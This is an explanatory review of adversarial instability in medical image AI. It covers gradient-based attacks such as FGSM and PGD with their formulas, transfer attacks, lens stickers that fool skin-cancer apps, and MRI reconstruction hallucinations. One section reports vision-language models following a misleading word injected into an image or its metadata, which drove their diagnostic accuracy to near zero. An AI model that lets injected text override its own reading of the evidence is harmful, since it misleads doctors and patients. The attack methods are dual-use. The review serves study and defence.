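# Unstable neural network diagnoses under small image changes, and whether the wrong output can be detected

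## How a classifier turns an image into a diagnosis, and what a conflicting pair shows

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a photograph of a mole or a chest X-ray, and returns a diagnosis. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training on labelled examples. These networks can be unstable, which Higham (2023), in *Can We Rely on AI?*, defines as having an output that is extremely sensitive to changes in the input. In medical imaging, this means a change too small for anyone to see can reverse a diagnosis. This raises the questions of whether software can detect its own wrong outputs and which output a doctor should believe when two conflict.

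*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, gives an example from dermatology. A neural network classified a dermoscopic image (a magnified photograph of the skin) of a benign mole as benign with more than 99% confidence. The researchers then added a pattern that looks like random noise but that they had computed to disrupt the network as much as possible while changing no pixel by more than a tiny amount. The resulting image looks the same as the original, but the same network classified it as malignant with 100% confidence.

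The mole example comes from *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, in which Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built and tested three classifiers, for skin, retinal and chest images. All three were vulnerable to attack, but none was a clinical product. On the study's code page, *adversarial medicine*, Finlayson asked readers not to use the models for any medical purpose, having noticed "some big problems in these datasets". The example is therefore good evidence that a reasonably accurate network can reverse its diagnosis in this way, but weak evidence about any particular device on sale.

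### From pixels to a diagnostic probability

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers, for red, green and blue. Each number usually has 8 bits, so it takes one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255. Programmers commonly shrink the image to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it, which leaves 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. They often also divide each number by 255, so that 0 is dark, 1 is full brightness, and one level is 1/255, or about 0.004. Because an 8-bit file discards detail finer than one level, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that a classifier should not respond differently to two images whose corresponding numbers all differ by less than one level.

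A neural network turns the 150,528 numbers into a single number, the score, through many steps of simple arithmetic. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the values in a small patch of the image by a set of weights, adds up the products, and passes on the total, usually after replacing a negative total with zero. The next layer does the same to the totals from the first, and so on until the last layer produces the score. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels on a large set of example images. For the mole, the 2018 team started from ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network already trained to classify everyday photographs, and trained it further on skin images labelled benign or malignant.

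The score, s, can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The result, p, is the diagnostic probability, here the probability of malignancy. A score of s = 0 gives p = 0.5, s = −4.6 gives p = 0.01, and s = 4.6 gives p = 0.99. Some networks produce one score per diagnosis, and with two diagnoses, s is the difference between the scores. When the output is "benign", researchers report 1 − p as the confidence.

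More than 99% benign means the mole's score was below about −4.6. The printed 100% must be rounded, because the sigmoid never quite reaches 1. If Finlayson and colleagues rounded to the nearest whole percent, the second score was at least 5.3. The perturbation therefore moved the score by roughly ten points or more, from a confident benign diagnosis to a confident malignant one.

The diagnostic probability is the sigmoid's output, and the formula doesn't guarantee that diagnoses given a probability of 99% are right 99 times out of 100. Researchers have to count correct answers to establish how well the probability matches their actual frequency.

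### Thresholds, sensitivity and AUROC

To turn a probability into a diagnosis, somebody has to choose a threshold. A common choice is 0.5, which some of the systems in a recent meta-analysis use (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*). Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the classifier calls diseased, but reduces specificity, the share of healthy cases that it calls healthy.

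*Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023) shows that a threshold set to catch nearly all melanomas can produce many false alarms. In this clinical study, called PROVE-AI, the researchers tested an open-source classifier on 603 lesions that dermatologists had already chosen for biopsy, 95 of which turned out to be melanomas. Before the study began, they fixed the threshold at the level that had caught 95% of melanomas in an older set of images. The classifier then caught 92 of the 95 melanomas, a sensitivity of 96.8%. It cleared only 190 of the 508 other lesions, a specificity of 37.4%, and the remaining 318 were false alarms. A different threshold would have given different figures from the same scores.

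The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a classifier separates melanomas from harmless lesions, and it does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier that Marchetti and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.857. The 2018 skin classifier had an AUROC of 0.858 on its own test images, but the two sets of images differ too much for a fair comparison.

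All of these are averages over unaltered images, so they don't measure what happens when an image changes slightly. A classifier can have good averages and still be severely unstable. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues pooled prospective studies of melanoma diagnosis and found a sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 75.6% for AI alone, against 78.6% and 75.3% for dermatologists. These results suggest that the software and the doctors are about equally reliable on unaltered images, although the studies are few and most of them preselected suspicious lesions. The results don't measure performance on altered images.

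### How small changes add up

A perturbation is a change to an image that is small by some stated measure and leaves the true diagnosis the same. The perturbation bound, ε, is the largest change allowed. The most common measure is the maximum norm, under which ε is the most that any single pixel value may change. An adversarial example is an image with a perturbation computed to make a classifier give a wrong output.

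How much the bound ε lets a pixel change depends on the scale of the pixel values. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues set ε at 0.02, which is about five of the 255 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about two and a half if they run from −1 to 1.

A linear classifier is the simplest kind that can show how such a change reverses a diagnosis. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a score, and applies the sigmoid to turn the score into a probability. Suppose the classifier has 150,528 inputs, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a mole receives a score of −4.6, which gives a probability of malignancy of 0.01.

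Now somebody who knows the weights adds 2/255 to every input with a positive weight and subtracts 2/255 from every input with a negative weight. Each change is two brightness levels and raises the score by only 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.00008, but the 150,528 changes together raise it by 11.8. The score goes from −4.6 to 7.2, and the probability of malignancy rises to more than 0.999.

Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 2/255, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by 0.01 × 2/255 × √150,528, or about 0.03.

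| Change to the image | Score | Probability of malignancy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.6 | 0.01 |
| 2/255 per input, random signs | about −4.6, give or take 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1/255 per input, harmful direction | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| 2/255 per input, harmful direction | 7.2 | above 0.999 |

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst perturbation within the bound changes the score by ε × m × n. The bound limits each pixel separately, so the effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels. In a 32 by 32 pixel version of the picture, with weights of the same size and the same starting score, the same two-level change adds only 0.24 to the score, raising the probability from 0.010 to 0.013.

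The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for a linear classifier using ordinary straight-line distance, treating an image as a point in a space with one dimension per input. It shows that a small perturbation is enough to change the diagnosis whenever the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. In the example, that length is 0.01 × √150,528, or 3.9, and the score is 4.6, so the nearest image with the opposite diagnosis is at a distance of 4.6/3.9, or about 1.2. A uniformly mid-grey image is about 194 from zero on the same scale, so a comparatively very small change in the right direction reverses the diagnosis.

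Random changes are very unlikely to hit that direction. To lift the score from −4.6 to 0, random signs would have to produce a shift about 150 times the typical one, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of that is below one in 10^4,900. Finlayson and colleagues likewise write that the mole's perturbation had "near-zero probability of occurring by chance". They conclude that adversarial examples show that models which may otherwise work well are susceptible to manipulation. That seems right for pixel-by-pixel noise. But ordinary changes, such as a tilt of the camera, are not random noise, so this does not show how often they have a similar effect.

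The weights in the example are invented, but the effect also occurs in trained linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate on test images was 1.6%, and it rose to 99% after the worst perturbation with ε = 0.25. The change was plainly visible, although people can still read the digits. The images have only 784 pixels, so each pixel has to change more than in a larger image.

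Real diagnostic networks are not linear. The influence of one pixel on the score depends on all the others, so an attacker has to work out the harmful direction for each image, take a small step, and work it out again. The 2018 team took 20 such steps per image. The linear example shows only how small changes can add up. Why training leaves real networks vulnerable to them has to be answered by experiments.

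### What a conflict between two outputs reveals

Two nearly identical images of the same lesion or organ that receive opposite diagnoses from one classifier form a conflicting pair. The mole and its altered copy are such a pair. It is easy to run together three questions about them:

- Do the two outputs conflict?
- Which of the two outputs is wrong?
- Given one image alone, with nothing to compare it with, can an algorithm flag that its output is unreliable?

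Finding out whether two outputs conflict takes no medical knowledge at all. One runs the classifier on both images and compares the answers. And when only two diagnoses are possible, and the truth is the same for both images, exactly one of two conflicting answers is wrong. This is a matter of logic, and it holds however good the classifier is. Over any collection of conflicting pairs, a classifier is right on exactly half of the images, as a coin would be. (With more than two diagnoses the guarantee lapses. Some of the systems that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues reviewed choose among seven, and there both answers can be wrong.)

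The conflict does not show which answer is wrong. Readers of the *Science* article know that "malignant" was wrong because the mole came with a label from outside the network. The diagnosis for the unaltered image is not always the correct one. The classifier in the PROVE-AI study missed three melanomas on unaltered images, and if a perturbation pushed one of those scores over the threshold, the altered copy would get the correct diagnosis. When the pair is two photographs taken a second apart, neither is an altered copy of the other.

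Suppose that perturbing the image could reverse the classifier's output for every one of the 603 lesions in that study, and that a doctor receives the original and perturbed images of one lesion without knowing which is which. Before the classifier runs, the chance of melanoma is 95 in 603, or 16%. The classifier would label one image "benign" and the other "melanoma" whether or not the lesion was harmless, so the chance is still 16% after the doctor sees the conflicting outputs, and they don't help with the diagnosis.

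Choosing the more confident answer would not help the doctor with the mole, because both answers came with near-certainty. Across all the skin images in the 2018 study, this rule would tend to mislead. The network's average confidence was 94.1% on unaltered images and 100% on images altered with full access to the network, all of which it misclassified.

The usual reference for diagnosing a skin lesion is a pathologist's reading of the biopsy, but pathologists sometimes disagree. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* reports major discrepancies between first and second readings in 30 of 121 cases at a specialist melanoma unit. In ten of them, the first reading was melanoma and the second was a benign mole, and in five it was the reverse. A referral unit probably sees a higher proportion of hard cases, so the rate may be lower elsewhere. If a lesion has a definite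 diagnosis, exactly one output of a conflicting pair is wrong, but for some lesions nobody can say with confidence which one.

A clinic would usually have to decide whether to flag an image without a second version to compare it with. Creating a second version by adding random noise would not have helped with the linear classifier above, because its score would be near −4.6 on the original image and near 7.2 on the altered one, and noise would move either score by only about 0.03. A flag could mean that somebody has altered the image or that the diagnosis is wrong. A wrong diagnosis doesn't imply an altered image, since classifiers make plenty of mistakes on images that nobody has touched. The University of Cambridge, describing work by the mathematicians Anders Hansen and Matt Colbrook, notes that recognising a mistake can be harder for an AI system than producing a correct result.

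Some conflicting pairs are less alarming than the mole. If the threshold is 0.5 and a lesion has a diagnostic probability of 0.49, an increase to 0.51 reverses the diagnosis but changes the score by only 0.08. For the linear classifier, a probability of 0.49 corresponds to a score of −0.04. Random noise of two brightness levels typically shifts the score by 0.03, so it would push this lesion over the threshold about one time in ten.

 

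A probability so close to the threshold is a warning, and a clinic could send all such cases to a doctor. This would not catch the mole, because its two probabilities were at opposite ends of the scale. For the illustrations in their 2018 study, Finlayson and colleagues chose the unaltered images that the network classified with the highest probability, and the attack reversed those classifications too.

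Stability does not guarantee correctness either. A program that answered "benign" to every image would be perfectly stable. On the PROVE-AI lesions it would be right 508 times out of 603, or 84% of the time, but it would miss every melanoma. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, treat accuracy and stability as separate properties and ask when a trained network can have both. If a classifier calls a melanoma benign in the original image and under every perturbation within the bound, that lesion has no conflicting pair, so a search for conflicts would not find the error.

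## Experiments with perturbations computed to change the diagnosis

In a neural network, the direction of pixel changes that alters the diagnosis differs from one image to the next. Attackers find it from the gradient, which programmers already compute to train the network.

### How an attack finds the harmful direction

Training needs a measure of error, the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct diagnosis a low probability. For a benign mole, a common choice is

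L = −ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability of malignancy. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.999 gives a loss of 6.9. The training program works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, to find which pixel changes would raise the loss. The gradient has one number for each pixel value, which is positive if slightly increasing that value would raise the loss and negative if slightly decreasing it would.

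The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, keeps only the signs. It adds ε to every pixel value with a positive gradient and subtracts ε from every pixel value with a negative one:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

For a linear classifier, this single step gives the worst perturbation within the bound. For a neural network, the gradient is accurate only close to the image for which the attacker computed it, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and computes a new gradient after each. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, write one step as

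x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = clip( x⁽ⁱ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x⁽ⁱ⁾; θ), y)) )

Here f is the network, θ its weights, y the correct label and α the step size. The clip function takes any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original and puts it back at the bound. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. Two upward steps take it to 0.52. A third would take it to 0.53, so the clip function returns it to 0.52. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the pixel to 0.51. (The method climbs the loss, despite its name. Finlayson and colleagues describe it as descent on the negative loss.)

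PGD does not always find the worst perturbation, because the loss can have many separate peaks and the steps may climb a low one. A failed attack therefore does not prove that the image has no adversarial example.

The formula requires the weights θ, which the attacker knows only in a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker usually trains a substitute network, called the surrogate, computes the perturbation against it, and submits the altered image to the target network. The attack succeeds if the target makes the same mistake as the surrogate. Other black-box attacks send the target many images and use its outputs to find a perturbation.

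### The 2018 attacks on retinal, chest and skin classifiers

Besides the skin classifier, Finlayson and colleagues built classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They trained all three on public image collections, starting from the same pretrained ResNet-50 network. They set aside roughly 12% to 15% of the images for testing and attacked those with 20 steps of PGD and ε = 0.02. For the black-box attacks, the surrogate was a network of the same design that they trained separately.

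The table gives the accuracy of each classifier, with its average confidence in brackets.

| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (90.4%) | 94.9% (96.1%) | 87.6% (94.1%) |
| PGD, white-box | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% (90.9%) | 15.1% (92.6%) | 37.9% (92.0%) |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% (80.8%) | 92.1% (95.8%) | 67.5% (85.6%) |
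| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% (99.2%) | 0% (98.8%) | 0% (99.7%) |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% (97.5%) | 9.7% (83.3%) | 1.4% (97.6%) |

Under the white-box attack, every diagnosis was wrong on all three tasks. The attack was designed to produce the wrong diagnosis, so the 12.4% of skin images that the classifier already got wrong stayed wrong. The diagnosis reversed on the other 87.6%, and each of those images forms a conflicting pair with its altered copy. The black-box attack was weaker on skin images, but it still reversed the diagnosis on at least 49.7% of them. Average confidence under that attack was 92.0%, close to the 94.1% for unaltered images, so a clinic watching for a drop in confidence would have seen little sign of the attack.

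Because accuracy was 0% and there were only two possible diagnoses, a doctor who knew that somebody had attacked every image in this way could get every diagnosis right by reversing the output. The attack used the correct label to choose the wrong answer, so the correct answer was still recoverable, but the doctor does not know that an attack took place.

The patches in the table differ from the other changes because they are easily visible. The researchers computed a single pattern that pushes the classifier towards a chosen diagnosis on average across many images, positions and rotations. The same patch can then be added to any image without further computation. Because any patch hides part of the picture, the researchers used as a control a patch made from the real image to which the classifier gave the highest probability of the chosen diagnosis. Accuracy on skin images fell from 87.6%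 to 67.5% with the real-image patch and to below 2% with the computed patches, so hiding part of the picture explains only a small part of the effect.

The control with real patches looks less harmless when measured by AUROC, which fell to 0.48 for skin and 0.54 for chest X-rays, about as good as guessing. This is not very surprising, since a piece of a melanoma photograph adds real signs of melanoma to the image. The results include no matching control for PGD, such as random noise of the same strength.

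Finlayson and colleagues were mainly worried about fraud. An insurer might one day pay for removing a mole only if a classifier confirms that surgery is necessary, and a dishonest dermatologist could then perturb borderline images to get that confirmation. They point to a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. The case shows that the motive exists, but it involved no perturbed images.

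One of their proposed remedies needs no medical knowledge. A camera or scanner could store a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, as soon as it takes the image. Any later change to the file would give a different hash, which would expose the tampering. The hash would not help if somebody interfered before the image was taken, for example by fixing a patch to the lens.

### Whether people can see the changes

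Finlayson and colleagues judged their PGD perturbations invisible but did not test this on observers. Allyn, Allou and colleagues (2020) raised that objection in *Adversarial attack on deep learning-based dermatoscopic image recognition systems* and ran a small test themselves. They trained a 201-layer network on 80% of HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images in seven categories. They then trained a second network to produce a perturbation for each image that would make the first network classify it as an ordinary mole.

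The attack made the classifier label every altered image a mole. Accuracy on the 2,003 test images fell only from 84% to 67%, a milder drop than in the 2018 results, because about two-thirds of the images in the collection are moles. The classifier detected 58% of melanomas before the attack and none afterwards. (The paper's text swaps the usual definitions of precision and recall, but the figures for moles show that its table follows the usual ones.) The classifier was weak even on unaltered images, missing 42% of melanomas, so the result might not carry over exactly to a better one. However, the attack took little effort, as the whole study required less than five hours of human labour.

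Two observers then tried to pick out the altered images among 50 chosen at random. Together they flagged 58.3% of the altered images and 57.5% of the unaltered ones, so they could not usefully tell the two apart. They also agreed with each other less often than chance would predict. The margins of error are wide with only two people and 50 images, and the study does not establish what an experienced dermatologist would notice. It does support the claim that these changes are at least hard to see.

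Visibility also depends on the type of image. Bortsova and colleagues found that perturbations with ε = 0.02, about two and a half brightness levels on their scale, were almost invisible in retinal photographs and tissue slides but subtly visible in chest X-rays. The paper's first authors judged this by eye and recommended a blinded study with medical experts. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* used a more careful method, showing a blinded doctor three tissue images at 50 attack strengths to estimate when the noise became visible, but it still relied on one observer. A claim that a perturbation is "imperceptible" usually means that ε was small or that the researchers could not see the change themselves.

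### What makes a black-box attack succeed

An attacker outside the company that makes a classifier would normally have to work without its weights. The 2018 black-box results suggest that this is easy, but the surrogate and target in those experiments had the same design, started from weights learned on everyday photographs, and trained on the same medical images. Bortsova and colleagues varied these conditions one at a time for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and images of lymph-node tissue. They used two network designs and averaged the results over PGD and the fast gradient sign method, with ε = 0.02.

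They also ran a control that was missing from the 2018 results, in which they randomly moved the changes in each computed perturbation to different pixels. On retinal photographs, the fast gradient sign method lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.44, while the shuffled version lowered it only to 0.85. On chest X-rays and tissue images, the shuffled version had no measurable effect. The drop in performance therefore came almost entirely from the arrangement of the changes, as it did for the linear classifier. Shuffled noise did noticeable harm only at higher strengths, lowering the retinal AUROC to 0.73 at ε = 0.06.

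This table shows how the AUROC changed under attack when the surrogate and the target had more or less in common.

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pretrained, same design | 0.94 → 0.00 | 0.78 → 0.31 | 0.87 → 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different designs | 0.94 → 0.24 | 0.78 → 0.50 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Neither pretrained, same design | 0.86 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.41 |
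| Neither pretrained, different designs | 0.86 → 0.55 | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.87 → 0.71 |
| Neither pretrained, same design, different patients | 0.86 → 0.56 | 0.75 → 0.56 | 0.87 → 0.67 |

Shared pretraining made the attack on retinal photographs very effective, even between networks of different designs. Bortsova and colleagues think that pretrained networks keep some of what they learned from everyday photographs, so different networks draw similar boundaries between diagnoses. The results for the three image types fit this explanation. Pretraining improved accuracy most for retinal photographs, less for chest X-rays and not at all for tissue. It also strengthened the attack most for retinal photographs and less for chest X-rays, but weakened it for tissue.

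Training the surrogate and target on different patients weakened the attack on all three image types, although both sets of patients came from the same collection. Even so, when the researchers trained a pretrained retinal classifier on only 3,906 images and attacked it with a surrogate trained on none of them, its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.13.

The 2018 black-box figures therefore come from conditions close to ideal for the attacker. Bortsova and colleagues also question a conclusion of *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019). That study gave the attacker full access and used the same three kinds of image as Finlayson and colleagues. It found that medical classifiers are easier to attack than classifiers of everyday photographs because smaller perturbations are enough. In the black-box tests, however, perturbations became visible before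 they reached full strength.

Bortsova and colleagues recommend that manufacturers use less standard designs, rely less on public data and avoid publishing the details. But pretraining raised the retinal AUROC from 0.86 to 0.94 on unaltered images, so a clinic that gave it up to hinder attackers would get more wrong diagnoses in ordinary use.

All these experiments show that small changes to ordinary medical images can reverse the diagnosis, and that a fairly simple program can find those changes. They cannot show how often this would happen in a clinic. An accuracy of 0% applies only to images that researchers deliberately altered, in most cases knowing the correct label. The rate in a clinic would depend on how many people have both a reason to tamper with images and the access to do it, and these studies measured neither.

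### Perturbations that corrupt a scan before anyone reads it

An MRI scanner does not record a picture. It records a set of radio measurements, and software reconstructs the picture from them. To save time, scanners often take fewer measurements than the picture has pixels, and the software has to fill in the rest. Neural networks do this well. But Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, found that they can also be unstable. For a true image x with measurements y = Ax, they searched for a small change r to the image that made

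‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖

as large as possible, where f is the reconstruction network. They tested six networks for MRI and CT. Several produced severe distortions after changes that were barely visible or invisible, and some of the false features were hard to recognise as errors. In one test, a small heart symbol that the researchers had drawn on a brain scan gradually vanished from the reconstruction.

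A corrupted picture is worse in one respect than a reversed diagnosis. A doctor can check a classifier's answer by looking at the lesion, but if the picture itself is corrupted, the doctor and any diagnostic software both look at the same corrupted picture, so they may agree and both be wrong.

Antun and colleagues found that the same perturbations barely affected older methods, which rely on mathematical assumptions about what images look like. In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021), Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel objected that Antun and colleagues had computed the perturbations only for the networks, and that a fair comparison needs perturbations computed separately for each method. They attacked both kinds of method on ten knee scans and found that each method was vulnerable to perturbations made for it. Perturbations computed against an older method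 badly damaged its pictures but had only a mild effect on a neural network. The objection seems right, and a 2024 review of the field, *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, found no conclusive evidence that neural networks are more sensitive than the older methods.

Darestani and colleagues also note that a scanner is a closed system with no obvious adversary. The worry is that a patient's movement or a failing part could have a similar effect. There is some evidence that harmful changes can occur without an adversary. In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) added ordinary random noise to a heart scan, and one of the unstable networks introduced a false dark area. Their clearest example was the worst of 100 random tries, picked by eye. They also proved that such failures have a probability above zero under reasonable assumptions about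 noise, but the probability could still be tiny.

In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) made networks draw a chosen detail, a short white line, in the middle of brain and knee scans. They changed each raw measurement by at most 0.000001 in the units of the data. They conclude that standard measures of image quality cannot reliably detect the false detail. They calculated those measures by comparing the reconstruction with one from unaltered measurements, which a clinic would not have. The attack was not always precise. For one network, average similarity on brain scans fell to 0.68, where 1 means identical, which suggests that much more changed than a short line.

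### Attacks on current systems

Most of the results so far are several years old and concern research networks, but newer work suggests that the weakness persists. Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025), in *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, found that three kinds of black-box attack reliably degraded up-to-date skin classifiers. In pathology, many groups now build on foundation models, which are large networks that learn general features from huge numbers of tissue images and can then be adapted to particular tasks. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes a single perturbation that degrades performance across different images and models. An attacker can use it without having the patient's image or knowing the diagnosis, which removes one of the practical obstacles to the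 earlier attacks.

Oda and Takemoto (2025), in *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, tested three downloadable phone apps advertised as using neural networks, without access to their internals. They trained 11 surrogate networks on public skin images and used each to compute a pattern of 25 coloured dots. They printed the patterns on transparent film, stuck them over the camera lens and photographed skin lesions displayed on a monitor.

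A sticker with the pattern from the surrogate model that had done best in digital tests raised one app's error rate on 100 melanomas from 33% to 83%. The other two apps were each tested on 20 melanomas, and their error rates rose from 60% to 85% and from 15% to 60%. Errors on harmless moles stayed the same or fell slightly, so the sticker seems to have made the apps less likely to diagnose melanoma in general, which sometimes corrected a false alarm.

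These are the closest results to real use, but they have several weaknesses. Two of the apps were tested on only 20 melanomas, and one of those already missed most of them without a sticker. For two of the apps, the researchers photographed each lesion up to three times and counted an error if any photograph gave a wrong answer, which raises the error rates. Random dots had almost no effect in digital tests, but the researchers did not report putting a random sticker on a real camera, so some of the apps' added errors could come from having any coloured film over the lens. At an opacity of 0.2, a single dot can also change a pixel by up to a fifth of the brightness range, which is ten times the bound in the 2018 study if that study's pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The picture still looks normal apart from a slight shift in colour.

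Vision-language models, general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT that accept both pictures and text, can be attacked without computing a gradient. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, gave 52 dermoscopic images, half of them melanomas, to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 through their public websites in April 2026. They then added one misleading word, "malign" for the harmless moles and "benign" for the melanomas, in a corner of each picture, in the file's hidden metadata, or in both.

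Accuracy fell from 58–62% to 0–2%, wherever the word appeared. Stated confidence barely changed for Claude and Gemini and rose by about six points for GPT-5.4. Most of the models' other answers, such as the patient's sex or the body part, did not change.

This is prompt injection, the insertion of text that a model treats as information or as an instruction, and it differs from the perturbations discussed so far. An adversarial example exploits pixel patterns that mean nothing to a person, whereas the model interprets the word "benign" as a reader would and bases its diagnosis on it. The metadata would not affect a classifier that takes only pixels. The inserted word was always wrong, so a model that always copied it would score 0%, and the models scored close to that. The experiment shows that these models gave a label more weight than their own reading of the lesion, but not that this reading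 was unstable.

Güler and colleagues asked each model about every image three times. On the unaltered images, the models gave conflicting answers for 15% to 25% of the lesions, which can happen because such models generate words partly at random. With the misleading word inserted, the three answers agreed in at least 98% of cases. Someone who repeated the question to check the answer would have found the wrong diagnoses more consistent than the original ones.

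## Tests with ordinary changes such as rotation, brightness and a second photograph

Attacks succeed because somebody searches for a harmful change. A clinic also needs to know how often a diagnosis reverses by accident, for example because a nurse held the camera at a different angle or the room was darker. Some researchers measure this by editing a photograph on a computer, and others by photographing the same lesion several times. Most of these changes are easy to see when the images are side by side, but none should alter the diagnosis.

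### Melanoma classifiers tested on edited photographs

For *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2021), Young, Fernandez and colleagues built classifiers to distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles. They started with a 50-layer network trained on everyday photographs and trained four versions on different mixtures of dermoscopic and ordinary skin images. Each version averaged the outputs of five networks. The figures below are for the version trained on all the images, and the other versions gave similar results.

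The researchers used seven test sets. Three contained images hand-picked for quality, and the other four came from routine care at two medical centres in San Francisco. One of the routine sets held 101 lesions that doctors had referred for diagnosis from photographs. Fourteen dermatologists also assessed these lesions, and the classifier performed about as well as they did. The researchers set the classifier's threshold to catch the same share of melanomas as the dermatologists did, which for this test set meant a diagnostic probability of 20.9%.

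They then changed the brightness and contrast of each image, flipped it horizontally and rotated it. Across the three test sets that dermatologists had also assessed, the median change in the probability of melanoma was only 0.014. Yet 16 of the 101 lesions (15.8%) received conflicting diagnoses, "melanoma" for some versions of the image and "benign" for others. With so few lesions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 24%. Across all the test sets, the edits produced wrong diagnoses for 6.5% to 22% of lesions. In one example, rotating a photograph of a melanoma made the classifier miss it.

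This surprised Young and colleagues, because they had taken the standard precaution of applying the same kinds of edit to the training images. The precaution probably helped. Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations* that classifiers trained partly on altered chest X-rays and breast ultrasound images made fewer errors on altered test images, and no more errors on unaltered ones. But a classifier can make fewer errors on average and still change its diagnosis for some patients when their images are altered.

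### How a small median change can go with frequent reversals

The median change can be as small as 0.014 while 15.8% of lesions are inconsistent because the median describes a single edit, whereas a lesion counts as inconsistent if even one of its edited versions lands on the other side of the threshold.

If each of 17 edits independently had a 1% chance of reversing the diagnosis, the chance of at least one reversal would be 1 − 0.99¹⁷, or about 16%. Real edits are not independent. Young and colleagues found that the diagnosis of the same lesion often reversed under several different edits, so the reversals were concentrated in a minority of unstable lesions, which the median barely reflects.

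The median also does not reflect the larger changes. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the changes, was 0.035, so at least a quarter of the edits must have moved the probability by 0.035 or more.

The effect of an edit also depends on the lesion's starting probability, because the sigmoid function is nearly flat close to probabilities of 0 and 1 and steep in between. The table shows the effect of an edit that raises the score by 1 in a single network with a threshold of 0.209.

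| Probability before the edit | Probability after | Change | Does the diagnosis reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.017 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.075 | No |
| 0.15 | 0.324 | 0.174 | Yes, to melanoma |
| 0.90 | 0.961 | 0.061 | No |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.006 | No |

The same change in score makes little difference for a lesion the network is sure about, but reverses the diagnosis of any lesion whose score starts between about 0.09 and 0.209. If most lesions in a test set are clear cases, the median change will be tiny no matter how often the diagnoses of borderline cases reverse.

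This suggests that many of the reversals involved lesions with a probability fairly near the threshold. These reversals are less alarming than the mole's, but they still matter because a doctor is most likely to want a second opinion on suspicious lesions near the threshold.

### Edits compared with a second photograph

Edited images only approximate what happens in a clinic. Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues compared edits with real repeat photographs in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (*European Journal of Cancer*, March 2021). They trained three common network designs five times each to tell melanomas from moles, and averaged the results. They then made 11 edited copies of a test set, each with a single change of orientation, zoom or brightness, and six more that combined several stronger changes.

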